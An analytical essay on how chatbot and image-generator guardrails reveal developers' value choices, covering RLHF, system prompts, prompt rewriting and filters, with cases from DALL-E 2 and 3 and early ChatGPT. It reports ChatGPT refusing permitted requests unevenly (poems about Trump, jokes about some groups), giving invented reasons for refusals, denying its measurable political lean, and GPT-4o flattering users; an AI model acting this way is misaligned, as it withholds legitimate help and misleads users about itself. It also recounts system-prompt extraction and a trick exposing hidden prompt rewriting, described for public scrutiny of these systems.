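# How crude chatbot guardrails exposed developers' value choices

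## How developers set a chatbot's values, and what users can see of it

A chatbot guardrail is any mechanism that a developer adds to keep a language model's outputs within chosen limits. Some guardrails enforce limits that hardly anyone disputes, such as a ban on helping to build a bomb. Others settle questions on which informed people disagree, such as whether a chatbot should write a persuasive speech for one side of a political argument, or whether it should put a warning at the top. A value choice is a decision of this second kind, about what a system should favour, avoid or show by default. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, concedes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that models often work where "there is no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree". Somebody still has to pick a default, though ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025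 and OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that "a single default can't capture every preference".

Between 2022 and 2025, the public saw many of these choices in clumsy forms. Chatbots declined whole classes of requests whatever their purpose (a blanket refusal) or repeated fixed phrases such as "As an AI language model" (a stock disclaimer). Hidden instructions altered users' requests. People posted screenshots and argued about who had made these choices. On one reading, the clumsiness was useful to the public because it exposed choices that people would otherwise have missed. A related reading is that better engineering would have hidden the dispute without resolving it. Knowing which parts of a chatbot determine its values helps in judging both readings.

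### Six layers of control

Values enter at six points, and they differ a good deal in who controls them and what a user can see.

| Layer | Who can change it | How fast | What a user can notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Engineers who choose and filter the text | Slowest; the corpus comes before the training run | Almost nothing |
| Fine-tuning, including RLHF | Teams who write rater guidelines and weight the feedback | One new round of training per change | Tone, emphasis, learned refusals |
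| System prompt | The developer, and companies that build on its model | Hours | Nothing directly, unless the text leaks |
| Prompt rewriting | The developer's product team | Quick, since it needs no retraining | Details nobody asked for |
| Input and output filters | The developer | Quick, for the same reason | A warning or a blocked message |
| Canned text | Whoever controls the layer that produces it | As fast as that layer | The same phrase again and again |

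A user might ask a chatbot for a speech against immigration, and someone at the developer might prefer that the chatbot not help much.

The clearest early account of the training layers is OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023). In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word across billions of sentences and picks up some of their biases along with their grammar. The people who filter the text can shift those biases without meaning to. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) cites C4, a large web corpus whose makers tried to filter out harmful content and ended up removing African-American English and LGBTQ text. A similar filter could remove many arguments for restricting immigration because they share vocabulary with abuse. The speech would then come out flat, even though nobody involved had taken a view on immigration.

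Fine-tuning comes next, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, break it into three steps:

1. Human raters look at answers sampled from the model and, in the common version, mark which of two they prefer.
2. Engineers fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score *r* so that the scores reproduce the raters' preferences as closely as possible. Usually the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is taken to be 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).
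3. They adjust the chatbot to maximise the average score of its own answers, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.

A mild preference among raters can turn into near-uniform behaviour in the model. Suppose raters compare an unhedged speech against immigration with a slightly hedged one, and 60% prefer the hedged one. Those are odds of 1.5 to 1, so the fitted scores differ by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The standard penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. With that penalty, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of the hedged speech by 1.5^(1/β), or about 58 when β is 0.1. A model that began by writing the two versions equally often would now write the hedged one about 98% of the time, but a user could not tell this from any single answer. Real training only approximates the ideal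 solution, so these numbers are an illustration.

A chatbot's values therefore depend heavily on who the raters are and what the developer tells them. OpenAI released part of its rater guidelines in February 2023, and Kopytoff (2023) described them in Fortune in *‘I can’t answer that’*. The guidelines dated from July 2022 and were revised that December. They prescribed the reply "I can't answer that" for inappropriate requests. A section on "culture war" topics named abortion, homosexuality and transgender rights. The chatbot could supply "an argument for using more fossil fuels", but on genocide or terrorist attacks it was to describe the arguments of historical people and movements and make none in its own voice. Another rule barred content that promotes hate based on a protected characteristic. A speech against immigration falls somewhere between the fossil-fuel case and the hate rule,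 and a rater has to decide which it resembles more.

OpenAI held weekly meetings with its raters to settle questions like this, so its working guidance could change without any change to its public text. Casper and colleagues call the choice of instructions "a second layer of arbitrary choice", on top of the choice of raters. OpenAI had reported selecting raters for agreement with its own researchers' judgments, and about half of them were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals. Casper and colleagues also cite findings that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF, but say the exact cause is unclear. *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way* explains that Anthropic, a rival developer, relies instead on feedback from an AI model that applies a written list of principles. That shifts much of the choice of values from the raters to whoever writes the list.

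The system prompt is text that the developer places before the user's message. The model treats it as instructions, and the user normally does not see it. Companies that build products on a model can add their own text, and Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position is Power* that they do so without seeing what others have added. The team gave six commercial models information about 50 demographic groups, sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in the user's message. Every model described the groups with more bias when the information was in the system prompt. For the immigration speech, one hidden line about presenting both sides of political questions would be enough to make the model add a rebuttal that the user never requested.

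Prompt rewriting changes the user's request, rather than the instructions, before the model processes it. "Write a speech against immigration" might become "write a balanced speech about immigration". The change is hard to spot in text but can be obvious in images, as users of Google's Gemini found in February 2024. Filters are separate from the model and check its input or output. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it used a filter called the Moderation API to "warn or block" some unsafe content, and said it expected the filter to miss some unsafe content and wrongly flag some safe content. An output filter that mistook the immigration speech for hate speech would block it even though the model had already written it.

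Canned text is the exception because it can come from any layer. Ordinary software can insert a fixed message, raters can reward a phrase until the model produces it unprompted, or a hidden system prompt can require it, as in Neumann and colleagues' example of a health disclaimer. A user who sees the disclaimer can tell that a guardrail exists but learns very little about which layer produced it.

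The same preference can therefore reach the user as a flat refusal, a disclaimer above the text, or a slightly weak speech. Refusals, disclaimers and stray added words come from crude methods, meaning guardrails that leave a trace users can notice. The weak speech comes from a smooth method, which shapes the answer itself so that users can't detect it from any single answer. The same layer can use either kind of method. RLHF, for example, can teach a model to say "I can't answer that" or to write slightly worse speeches for one side.

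### Value choice or error?

A trace shows a user that something intervened, but not that anyone intended the result. Systems commonly depart from what their developers decided because of implementation errors. OpenAI gives four reasons why its models depart from its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how they should behave. Training may lag behind the latest rules or accidentally teach the opposite of a rule, and it can never cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave wrongly in a new situation.

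Tests give a rough measure of the gap between developers' published guidelines and their chatbots' behaviour. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 behavioural statements and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. In OpenAI's own tests, compliance with the Model Spec was 72% for GPT-4o, an older model, and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These rates come from chosen test scenarios, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary chats go wrong, but they do show that chatbots don't always behave as their developers intended.

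Published rules help users tell whether a chatbot's behavior is a bug or a policy. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant answer supplies the plan, and an answer that opens with ethical questions about tobacco counts as a violation. A user who gets such a lecture can now call it a bug, but before OpenAI published its rules, the same response could have been policy. However, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) warns that the public version may not include every detail.

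In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model began to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that this plainly contradicted the company's stated goals, so by that standard it was an error. An OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, first blamed a system message with unintended effects. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, posted the leaked text from before and after the message was changed, and the earlier version did tell the model to adapt to the user's "tone and preference". A few days later, OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), attributed the problem mainly to training, where several changes had combined badly, including a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

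People at OpenAI decided how much users' approval should count, and they decided to launch the model although expert testers had said it "felt" slightly off. Those were value choices, and they led to a model that flattered users, which nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted.

A refusal to write the immigration speech is harder to explain, because there is less evidence. The model may refuse because raters followed a guideline to reject such speeches, or because it applies the hate rule to requests that the rule's writers would have allowed. Asking again shows whether the refusal is a fluke, but consistent refusals don't prove intent, because a model can reliably repeat a mistake. Evidence from outside the conversation can settle the question: a written rule, a leaked prompt, an admission by staff, or whether the developer fixes or defends the behaviour when people complain.

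### The exposure claim and the concealment claim

The exposure claim is that crude methods showed the public value choices it would otherwise have missed. If "crude" means "leaves a trace users can notice", then it is true by definition that users could notice something. The claim still needs evidence that the trace came from a value choice and that the public had no other good way of learning about that choice. A case supports the claim if users spotted the trace first and the developer then confirmed a decision behind it, and counts against it if the trace was just a malfunction or the rule was already public.

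OpenAI's release of its rater guidelines is modest evidence that crude guardrails exposed developers' value choices. The company opened its February 2023 post by saying that users had shared outputs they considered biased or offensive, and that many of their concerns were valid. It then published some of the rules. It also said that it had seen misconceptions about how its systems worked, and described any political biases in the results as "bugs, not features". The complaints did prompt OpenAI to publish a document, but they didn't establish that users had understood the company's intentions correctly.

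In *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (1996), Susan Leigh Star and Karen Ruhleder studied a computer system meant to link about 1,400 biologists who worked on a tiny worm. One of the properties of infrastructure they listed is that it "becomes visible upon breakdown", as when people notice a bridge because it has washed out or the power supply because the lights have failed. They also argued that infrastructure is relative to the person, so a water system is background to a cook but the object of work to a plumber. Similarly, a failed guardrail shows ordinary users a layer of the chatbot that the developer's engineers could already see. But a washed-out bridge doesn't show why anyone built it, so the analogy doesn't extend to developers' reasons, which matter most here.

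A visible failure may misrepresent what the developer wanted, which is a serious objection to the claim that crude guardrails exposed developers' values. Users who inferred the values of C4's makers from what their filter removed would have been wrong. A weaker version of the claim still holds, because the failure shows that someone was steering the system and gives outsiders a reason to ask in what direction.

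System prompts seem like the crudest layer because they are a page of plain-language orders, but they stay hidden until they leak. Microsoft's cloud service has suggested prompt text that tells the model to keep its rules confidential. Neumann and colleagues note that a model's account of its own hidden prompt is unreliable, so users can't reliably learn the rules by asking the chatbot. A hidden prompt therefore counts as exposed here only once its effects show in the output or someone obtains a text that can be checked. The GPT-4o prompt met that test because of one persistent hacker and a blogger who asked for the files.

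The concealment claim, that smooth methods would have hidden the value dispute without resolving it, is harder to test because it is about something that did not happen. The best available evidence is what followed when developers did replace refusals with trained behaviour. The claim is more plausible if complaints fell while measured differences in how chatbots treated the two sides of an issue stayed the same. It is less plausible if those differences also shrank, or if people kept arguing as much as before because they had found other ways to examine the chatbots' values.

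The strongest reply to the concealment claim is that people can test trained behaviour, most simply by sending mirror-image requests and comparing the answers. Sometimes they don't even need a formal test. The company's own evaluations had missed GPT-4o's flattery, but early use made it clear within days of the launch that something was wrong. That was a gross change in behaviour, though, and subtler ones are harder to detect. One screenshot is enough to show a refusal to write the immigration speech. But if the model writes both speeches and blind judges find the one for immigration stronger 60% of the time, telling that apart from a coin toss takes roughly 200 comparisons, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A research group can do that in an afternoon, but hardly any users will.

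## 2022: Words secretly added to image requests

About four months before ChatGPT came out, users caught one of the earliest of these guardrails in DALL-E 2, an OpenAI system that turns written requests into pictures. When OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to a limited group in April 2022, the people in its pictures often matched stereotypes, and the company knew this. According to a press report archived by the AI Incident Database, OpenAI's own document on the system's risks used pictures of lawyers and flight attendants to illustrate gender and racial bias.

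On 18 July 2022 OpenAI announced a technique to make DALL-E's pictures of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". It worked "at the system level" when a request described a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI repeated this description in *DALL·E now available in beta*, with "CEO" as the example. It did not explain in either post what "system level" meant.

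The announcement's one number came from an internal evaluation, in which users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds when the technique was on. That is hard to interpret without a starting rate. If the figure is a ratio of two percentages, the starting rate was at most about 8%, since 12 times anything higher would exceed 100%. But the rise could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. The test also measured whether users saw diversity, and a set of pictures can look diverse without resembling the world's population.

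### How users found the added words

Andy Baio, a Twitter user, worked out the method the same day. As Offert and Phan recount in *A Sign That Spells* (2022), he asked DALL-E 2 for "a sign that spells" and stopped there. The trick works like this:

1. The user asks for a sign but leaves out its text, so the request ends at "spells" or "says".
2. The system finds no race or gender in the request and joins a word such as "black" to the end.
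3. The image model receives one continuous sentence, for example "a person holding a sign that says black". Nothing in it marks which words the user typed.
4. The model draws a sign with the added word on it.

Baio's images showed people holding signs with words like "woman", "Africa" and "Asian". New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022) reported that Richard Zhang of Adobe Research tried other wordings. The prompt "A person holding a sign that says" produced a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK". A request for a pixel-art stick figure in front of a sign produced a man with the caption "BLACK MALE", which suggests that the system could add a race and a gender together.

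Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, told New Scientist that DALL-E's images rarely contained coherent text unless the request included it. The signs were therefore good evidence that words users hadn't typed were reaching the model, but not of how often this happened or which words were on the list, because people share only the striking pictures. Another possible explanation was that many photographs of people with signs come from protests, so the model might fill an empty sign with a word about race or gender on its own. A simple control would be to ask for "a white man holding a sign that says". That request already gives a race and a gender, so under OpenAI's description the system should add nothing and the words should disappear.

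An OpenAI spokesperson eventually confirmed to New Scientist that the system modified "underspecified" requests by adding a race and gender "with weights based on the world's population". OpenAI declined to give the magazine access to run its own tests, so the claim about weights rests on the company's word. About three in five people live in Asia, so those weights should have made "Asian" the most common racial word, but a handful of screenshots is too few to test that. Baio's request also fits OpenAI's description poorly, because "a sign that spells" doesn't mention a person. Either the system added words more widely than OpenAI said, or it was bad at recognising which requests were about people.

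This episode only partly supports the claim that crude methods exposed developers' value choices. OpenAI had announced its goal before users discovered the method, and the weights became public because a journalist asked about the method. The weights were the most specific value choice. Pictures of firefighters could instead have matched the make-up of fire services or the population of the user's country, and either could be called accurate in some sense.

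### What the technique left alone

Offert and Phan argue that OpenAI's technique "did not fix the model but the user", though a user who compared pictures from before and after 18 July would naturally have assumed that OpenAI had improved the model.

A little notation makes the point clearer. Training gives the model a probability *P*(image | text) for each picture given a text. The technique leaves *P* as it was. For an underspecified request, the user now gets a picture drawn from the mixture

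Σ *q*(*w*) · *P*(image | request + *w*),

where *w* is the added wording and *q*(*w*) is how often the system adds it. OpenAI's decision about diversity sits in *q*, and its engineers could change that without retraining anything. The stereotypes sit in *P*, and they should come back whenever the system adds nothing.

The signs show that the text changed, but they don't prove that the model stayed the same. The spokesperson's account agrees with Offert and Phan that it did, and nothing in OpenAI's posts contradicts them. Their larger claims are shakier. They write that whiteness is so durable in the model that only blunt tools like hidden keywords can interrupt it, but OpenAI was already using a less blunt tool on a different bias in the same product. They also write that OpenAI's fix was mainly self-serving because it coincided with DALL-E's commercial launch. They are right about the timing,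 but it is weak evidence of motive.

### The correction that hardly anyone argued about

OpenAI had caused that bias itself. Before training DALL-E 2, its engineers ran automatic filters over hundreds of millions of captioned images to remove sexual and violent ones. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) explains that they set the filters to catch nearly all such images, even if many harmless ones were also removed. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

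The filters also removed more images of women than of men. The word "woman" became 14% less frequent in the captions, and "man" 6% less. OpenAI suspected that the web shows women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the filters might be biased. To see the effect, it trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image model. The version trained on unfiltered data produced more men than women when asked for "a ceo", while the one trained on filtered data produced almost only men.

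OpenAI compensated by giving some of the surviving images more weight in training. In its toy example, a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs from a dataset split evenly between them. Dogs then make up a third of the remaining images, and counting each one twice during training restores the balance. For the real data, engineers trained a classifier to estimate the probability *p* that an image came from the unfiltered set rather than the filtered one. Each image then got the weight *p*/(1 − *p*), so an image with *p* = 0.8 counted four times. With these weights, both words were within about 1% of their original frequency. OpenAI acknowledged that captions are only a proxy for what images show, but the improvement was large.

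This repair involved a value choice, because OpenAI had to decide what to restore the data to. It chose the unfiltered web images, which still led to more male CEOs than female ones, and declared the bias in the original data out of scope. So in the same year, in the same product, OpenAI corrected one bias towards the proportions of the web and another towards the population of the world. The strictness of the filter was also a value choice, because a looser one would have kept more images of women and let through more sexual images. OpenAI loosened its broad filters for the next model, DALL-E 3, partly to reduce the bias against images of women.

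Users couldn't detect the reweighting from any single picture, and the public had no unweighted DALL-E 2 to compare with. OpenAI published the method and the figures, in far more detail than it gave about the added words, so secrecy doesn't explain the lack of public reaction. The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects* covered the work as a piece of engineering.

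This lends some support to the idea that smooth methods hide value disputes, since even a published choice drew little argument when users had no trace of it to point to. But other differences between the two cases could also explain this. The reweighting changed nobody's request, undid damage OpenAI had done, and worked automatically, without anyone listing the groups to correct for. The sign was a joke about race that anyone with access could repeat in a minute. Two cases are too few to show which difference mattered most.

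### For and against adding words

The case for adding words starts from the fact that "firefighter" doesn't specify a face, so the model has to supply one. If nobody intervenes, it will supply whichever face was most common in its training data, which is also a default, although nobody at OpenAI deliberately chose it. In *DALLE*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one user had noticed that "beautiful women" produced white women, and suggested that "no default ethnicity" might better describe the new behaviour.

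Others in the thread were angry that OpenAI was changing their words without consent. One linked to pictures of "Mario as a real Italian man" in which the system had apparently overridden the ethnicity the user had stated. If so, this was an error by OpenAI's own standard, because the technique was meant for requests that didn't specify race or gender. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute complained to New Scientist that the secrecy left the public to speculate about what OpenAI had done. Sandra Wachter of Oxford called the technique "a sticking plaster" that made the system seem less biased without changing the culture behind its data. The Daily Beast's *Image Generators Like DALL-E Are Mimicking Our Worst Biases* objected that it didn't address the root cause.

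The forum's critics wanted OpenAI to fix the dataset instead, which does not fit well with their complaint about consent. A better dataset would change what "firefighter" produces at least as much, and users would get no more notice of it. They also couldn't detect the change by requesting a sign and leaving its text unfinished. The critics could fairly demand to be told about the added words, and OpenAI could have told them while still using the technique.

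### DALL-E 3 and "shadow prompting"

OpenAI went some way towards this with DALL-E 3 in October 2023, but it also rewrote requests far more heavily. ChatGPT now turned each request into a detailed description before the image model received it. In the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), which describes the model's risks, OpenAI wrote that it had "consciously chosen" to show more diverse people where a request left this open. Pictures from an early trial had mostly shown people who were white, young and female. OpenAI no longer claimed to be matching the world's population, and conceded that its default might not fit the demographics of "every, or even any" culture or region.

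OpenAI also admitted that the rewriting had side effects. One rewritten prompt about tiny potato kings in a palace of golden potatoes included a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles, standing among the potato citizens. OpenAI scored several versions of the system against its own idea of correct rewriting. The untuned version got 60.8 and the best got 77.1, but OpenAI launched one that got 64.0, citing speed, performance and user experience. It also decided for users how much waiting a more varied picture was worth.

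That month, the researcher and critic Eryk Salvaggio named the practice in *Shining a Light on “Shadow Prompting”* (Salvaggio, 2023). He compared it with shadow banning, in which a platform lets people post but hides their posts from everyone else. In shadow prompting, the user asks for something outside the rules, and the system quietly sends the model a tamer request. For instance, DALL-E 3 would replace Kim Jong-un with an unnamed political leader. Salvaggio accepted that some rewriting is harmless or useful, but he objected that users can't contest rules they don't know about, and that researchers can't find a model's real biases if their test requests never reach it. He wanted companies to disclose when they rewrite requests, to do it sparingly, and to give independent researchers access to data.

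A week later Willison (2023), in *Now add a walrus*, pointed out that anyone could read the rewritten prompt by clicking on the picture. "Shadow" was therefore too strong a word for the rewritten prompts, but it suited the rules behind them, which stayed hidden until users extracted them from ChatGPT. The rules required ChatGPT to specify "DESCENT and GENDER" for each person shown and to "silently modify" requests that named particular people. The extracted text is probably genuine. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* reported that different accounts got identical wording, and the rules match the practice in OpenAI's own document.

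Developers who built on the model could also see the rewritten text, in a field called "revised_prompt", though this didn't give them control over it. An early version of Microsoft's *What is prompt transformation?* offered customers a sentence to paste in if they wanted less rewriting. Microsoft's later *Prompt transformation* states that customers can't disable or customise the rewriting.

Within days of the launch, added words were again appearing as stray lettering in pictures, this time the phrase "ethnically ambiguous" in DALL-E 3's output, as Know Your Meme's *Ethnically Ambiguous AI Prompt Injection* documents. In late November, a user who had asked for Homer Simpson with swords pointed at him got a picture containing a garbled version of the phrase. A post explaining why drew more than 25,000 likes in a day. OpenAI had published its policy nearly eight weeks earlier, but most people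 don't read system cards or inspect data fields, and some first learned of the policy through the stray words.

DALL-E 3's rewritten prompts were visible, which made them more useful to researchers. In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) tested the model in March and April 2024, shortly after a similar mechanism in Google's Gemini had caused an uproar. ChatGPT rewrote "a group of rich people" to begin "A diverse group", but its rewrite of "rich people" didn't mention diversity, and the pictures showed little. They then requested "a successful person" 20 times. None of the rewritten prompts gave an ethnicity, gender or age, although the leaked rules had called for descent and gender every time. All 20 pictures showed a young man who appeared to be white. Because Baum and Villasenor could read the prompts, they could trace those traits to the image model itself. Offert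 and Phan had already argued, about DALL-E 2, that adding words to requests did not remove such traits from the model.

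## 2022 to 2023: ChatGPT's disclaimers and unequal refusals

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Its guardrails were visible in its answers, so users didn't need a trick like the unfinished sign to find them. ChatGPT would open with some version of "I'm sorry, but as an AI language model", explain that it had no opinions or had to stay neutral, and then often decline to help. People got this opening when they asked for a poem about a politician, an argument about energy or a definition of "woman".

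Some users decided that somebody had written the phrase by hand. Alexander Zubatov, a conservative commentator who had been studying ChatGPT since its launch, said in Semafor's *ChatGPT's creators can't figure out why it won't talk about Trump* that the disclaimers seemed "hard coded" and that someone had "their thumb on the scale". That was a reasonable guess, though RLHF can also produce a repeated phrase without anyone writing it.

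### How training spreads a phrase

*More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings* describes RLHF as rewarding a model for answers similar to the ones raters ranked highly, so the model's behaviour depends heavily on what counts as similar. OpenAI gave its raters a few broad categories and relied on the model to generalise to everything else. One example of its guidance was "avoid taking a position on controversial topics". A rater following that guidance has good reason to prefer a political answer that opens with a disclaimer over one that takes a side.

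The reward model then has to predict the rater's preference from the text. A balanced answer about abortion shares little vocabulary with a balanced answer about taxes, but the disclaimer is the same in both, which makes it an easy feature to learn. Suppose the reward model adds a fixed bonus *c* to any answer that contains the disclaimer. In the ideal solution described earlier, training then multiplies the odds of the disclaimer by e^(*c*/β) on every topic. With the earlier numbers (*c* = 0.41 and β = 0.1), the factor is about 58. A model that would have put the disclaimer in 1 in 100 replies to requests for jokes would now put it in about 37, even if no rater had ever compared two jokes.

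Real reward models can partly distinguish topics, so the spillover would be smaller than calculated, and the calculation doesn't prove that ChatGPT got its disclaimer this way. But the refusals look more like learned behavior than a fixed message, because the opening stayed much the same while the rest of the text changed from user to user.

The disclaimers were also misleading. David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, gave the 9 January 2023 version of ChatGPT 15 political quizzes. *Danger in the Machine* (Rozado 2023) reports that 14 of them classed its answers as left-leaning. When he asked ChatGPT directly about its politics, it mostly claimed to have none. Quizzes are a rough measure of political views, but a user who trusted the disclaimer would have been worse informed than one who had never seen it.

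### The poems about Trump and Biden

The best-known unequal refusal involved a pair of poems. On 31 January 2023 Henry Brechter, managing editor of the media-ratings site AllSides, opened a new account and asked ChatGPT for a poem admiring Donald Trump and another admiring Joe Biden. ChatGPT wrote only the Biden poem, according to AllSides' *Biased AI?*. The fact-checking site Snopes published a check with the same result that day. The next morning someone tweeted another version of the pair, and the tweet drew 29 million views. Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later cut ties with it, replied that it was "a serious concern".

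Others repeated the test with their own wording. *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023) describes the viral version. Fox Business' *ChatGPT 'woke bias'*, The College Fix's *ChatGPT refuses to write poem admiring Trump, produces poem praising Biden* (2023) and *Political Bias in ChatGPT*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, all report repeating it with the same result. ChatGPT wrote the Biden poem and refused the Trump poem every time, but its stated reasons for refusing varied.

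| Who reported it | What the user asked for | ChatGPT's stated reason for refusing Trump |
|---|---|---|
| AllSides | A poem admiring him | He is associated with divisive and controversial actions |
| *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* | A poem about his "positive attributes" | It does not produce partisan or political content |
| Fox Business | "Create a poem admiring" him | It has no personal opinions or political bias |
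| The College Fix | A poem admiring him | It cannot admire or criticise any political figure |
| *Political Bias in ChatGPT* | "Write a poem praising" him | It does not promote hate speech or glorify people involved in harmful actions |

None of these reasons can be the real rule. The College Fix's writer got five stanzas in praise of Biden less than a minute after reading that ChatGPT could not admire any politician. A model generates its explanation for a refusal the same way it generates a poem, so the explanation is poor evidence of the developer's policy. The difference in ChatGPT's responses to the two names is much better evidence, because several people got it independently and some of them were trying to check it. Fox's confirmation of the poems is more believable because Fox also said that it got a different result when it tried to reproduce a third reported answer. ChatGPT had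 reportedly defined "woman" in terms of gender identity, but Fox got "an adult human female".

It's less clear how long the problem lasted. On 3 February the Indian site DailyO reported that ChatGPT had fixed it. Thapa (2023), in *I asked ChatGPT to write a poem on Narendra Modi*, printed the end of a fairly positive poem about Trump. But he seems to have asked for poems "on" various leaders, without requesting admiration. ChatGPT may have been willing to write such poems all along, since the refusal Fox reported included an offer to write one that "objectively describes" Trump's legacy. The College Fix's article cites a tweet of 17 February and describes its refusal as recent, so the difference probably lasted at least two weeks after the story broke.

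People at OpenAI told Semafor that there had never been any rule or training designed to avoid Trump. The company's researchers had already noticed "refusals" where the model should have answered, and could not fully explain them. Semafor suggested that the model might have learned to treat Trump's name as a sign of an incendiary answer, even when asked for a harmless poem, because raters would have marked down incendiary answers of every kind and the web has a lot of vitriol about him.

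Semafor's explanation is plausible, but it doesn't explain why Thapa also got flattering verses about Vladimir Putin, who attracts plenty of vitriol himself. The insiders were anonymous and had an obvious interest in denying that a rule existed. Still, if the explanation is right, OpenAI's value choice was to make raters penalise inflammatory text, and the treatment of Trump was an unintended side effect.

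ChatGPT also treated Biden and Trump differently outside of poems. For *ChatGPT Experiments*, the GDELT Project, which monitors world news, took a summary of a television broadcast and added a sentence naming a public figure as its source. When the source was Biden, ChatGPT answered only that it had no record of him giving the information. When it was Trump, ChatGPT called the same text "false and fabricated". This comparison is cleaner than the poems because only the name differs and nobody is asking for praise.

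By contrast, another pair of prompts from The College Fix did not quite match. The publication's writer asked for a poem "on" gun control and one "against" it. ChatGPT wrote the first in favour of gun control and replaced the second with a poem about freedom. A fair comparison would have requested one poem for gun control and one against it.

### Jokes about men, women and gods

Users found a similar split in jokes. Awesome Capital's *Woke ChatGPT's 'built-in ideological bias' could do more harm than good* (2023), a blog's copy of a January article, reports that ChatGPT would joke about men but called jokes about women "derogatory or demeaning". It also refused to joke about overweight people. Months later, The College Fix's *ChatGPT tells jokes about Jews, won't produce jokes about Muslims* repeated the test and found the same split. ChatGPT told a joke about a man who put his money in the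 freezer because he wanted "cold hard cash", but answered a request for a joke about women with a short lecture on respectful language.

ChatGPT could have told the same joke about a woman by changing only the noun and the pronoun, and nobody would have found it demeaning. So it must have been reacting to the request rather than to what the joke would have contained. This was probably because jokes about women in the training data are more often sexist, or because raters had marked down more of them.

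In January 2023, a Hindu reader wrote to a scholar of religion to complain that ChatGPT joked about Hindu figures but not Christian or Muslim ones. The scholar confirms this in Religion Dispatches' *Via Jokes, ChatGPT Chooses Which Religious Traditions and Figures Deserve Respect*. ChatGPT told jokes about Krishna, Vishnu and Shiva but refused to joke about Jesus, Allah or Muhammad, on the grounds that such jokes could hurt religious feelings.

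The scholar then tried other names to find out which figures ChatGPT would joke about. It joked about Zeus, the trickster god Anansi and "god" in general, which suggested that it was grouping Hindu gods with mythical figures and protecting only what it recognised as religion. That hypothesis fits its refusal to joke about Ramakrishna, a nineteenth-century Hindu mystic, on the grounds that he was a religious figure. But it doesn't explain why ChatGPT joked about the Buddha, who is no more mythical than Jesus, or Fatima, whom it recognised as Muslim.

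Later testers found that ChatGPT refused jokes about different groups. Jerry Coyne, an emeritus professor at the University of Chicago, got jokes about Jews, Christians, Hindus and atheists, but not about Muslims or Mormons. He pointed out that jokes about Muslims exist online, so a lack of examples couldn't be the reason. Ynet's *ChatGPT avoids Muslim jokes, but antisemitic ones are fine* found that the version built on GPT-4 also joked about Jews but not Muslims, while the older GPT-3.5 refused both.

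Unequal treatment of religions was therefore easy to reproduce for many months, but no single rule fits all the results, as one would expect if the model was extrapolating from scattered feedback. Anyone drafting a policy on religious jokes would presumably have noticed that it protected Mormons but not Jews. The GPT-3.5 result also shows that a chatbot can pass these comparisons by refusing everyone. OpenAI would still have to decide whether equal treatment should mean telling both jokes or neither.

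### Rozado's test of the moderation filter

The poems and jokes came from the chatbot itself. In January 2023 Rozado tested OpenAI's separate moderation filter, to see how it scored the same hostile sentence about different groups:

1. He collected 356 adjectives for negative traits and behaviour.
2. He put each adjective into 19 sentence templates, which gave 356 × 19 = 6,764 sentences.
3. He filled in the name of a group, such as "women" or "Republicans", and repeated the whole set for each of nearly 80 labels.
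4. He ran the sentences through the moderation system and compared the average hate scores, which run from 0 to 1.

Sentences about women scored much higher than the same sentences about men. Which sex was named accounted for about 8% of the variation in scores, and the adjectives and templates accounted for the rest. Changing that one word produced a gap of roughly 0.6 standard deviations. Liberals scored higher than conservatives, and Democrats higher than Republicans, though the party gap was smaller. Disabled, Black and gay people were near the top of the ranking, and the wealthy were at the bottom. Rozado got similar results with other templates and with lists of 26 to 820 insulting adjectives.

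He concluded that the system mostly protected groups that the left regards as disadvantaged. As exceptions, he listed elderly people, poor people and people without much education, who got little protection, and liberals, who were protected but are not usually thought of as a vulnerable group.

His own ranking raises another problem with that reading. "Blacks" came second and "African Americans" nineteenth, although the two labels mostly describe the same people. "People without a disability" ranked above "Native Americans". These results would make sense if the system reacted to particular words that often appeared in the hateful examples it had learned from, but not if it had learned to protect disadvantaged groups. The two explanations could both be true, since people at OpenAI chose the examples and the definition of hate.

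OpenAI's written rule against hate based on a "protected characteristic" explains part of the ranking. Wealth and party membership usually don't count as protected characteristics, so low scores for the rich and for both parties are unsurprising. But the rule can't explain why Democrats scored higher than Republicans, or women higher than men, because it doesn't distinguish between the parties or between the sexes.

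His charts also plot average scores, which makes it hard to tell how many more messages the system would have blocked. He used artificial sentences with no context, whereas a real message might quote an insult in order to object to it.

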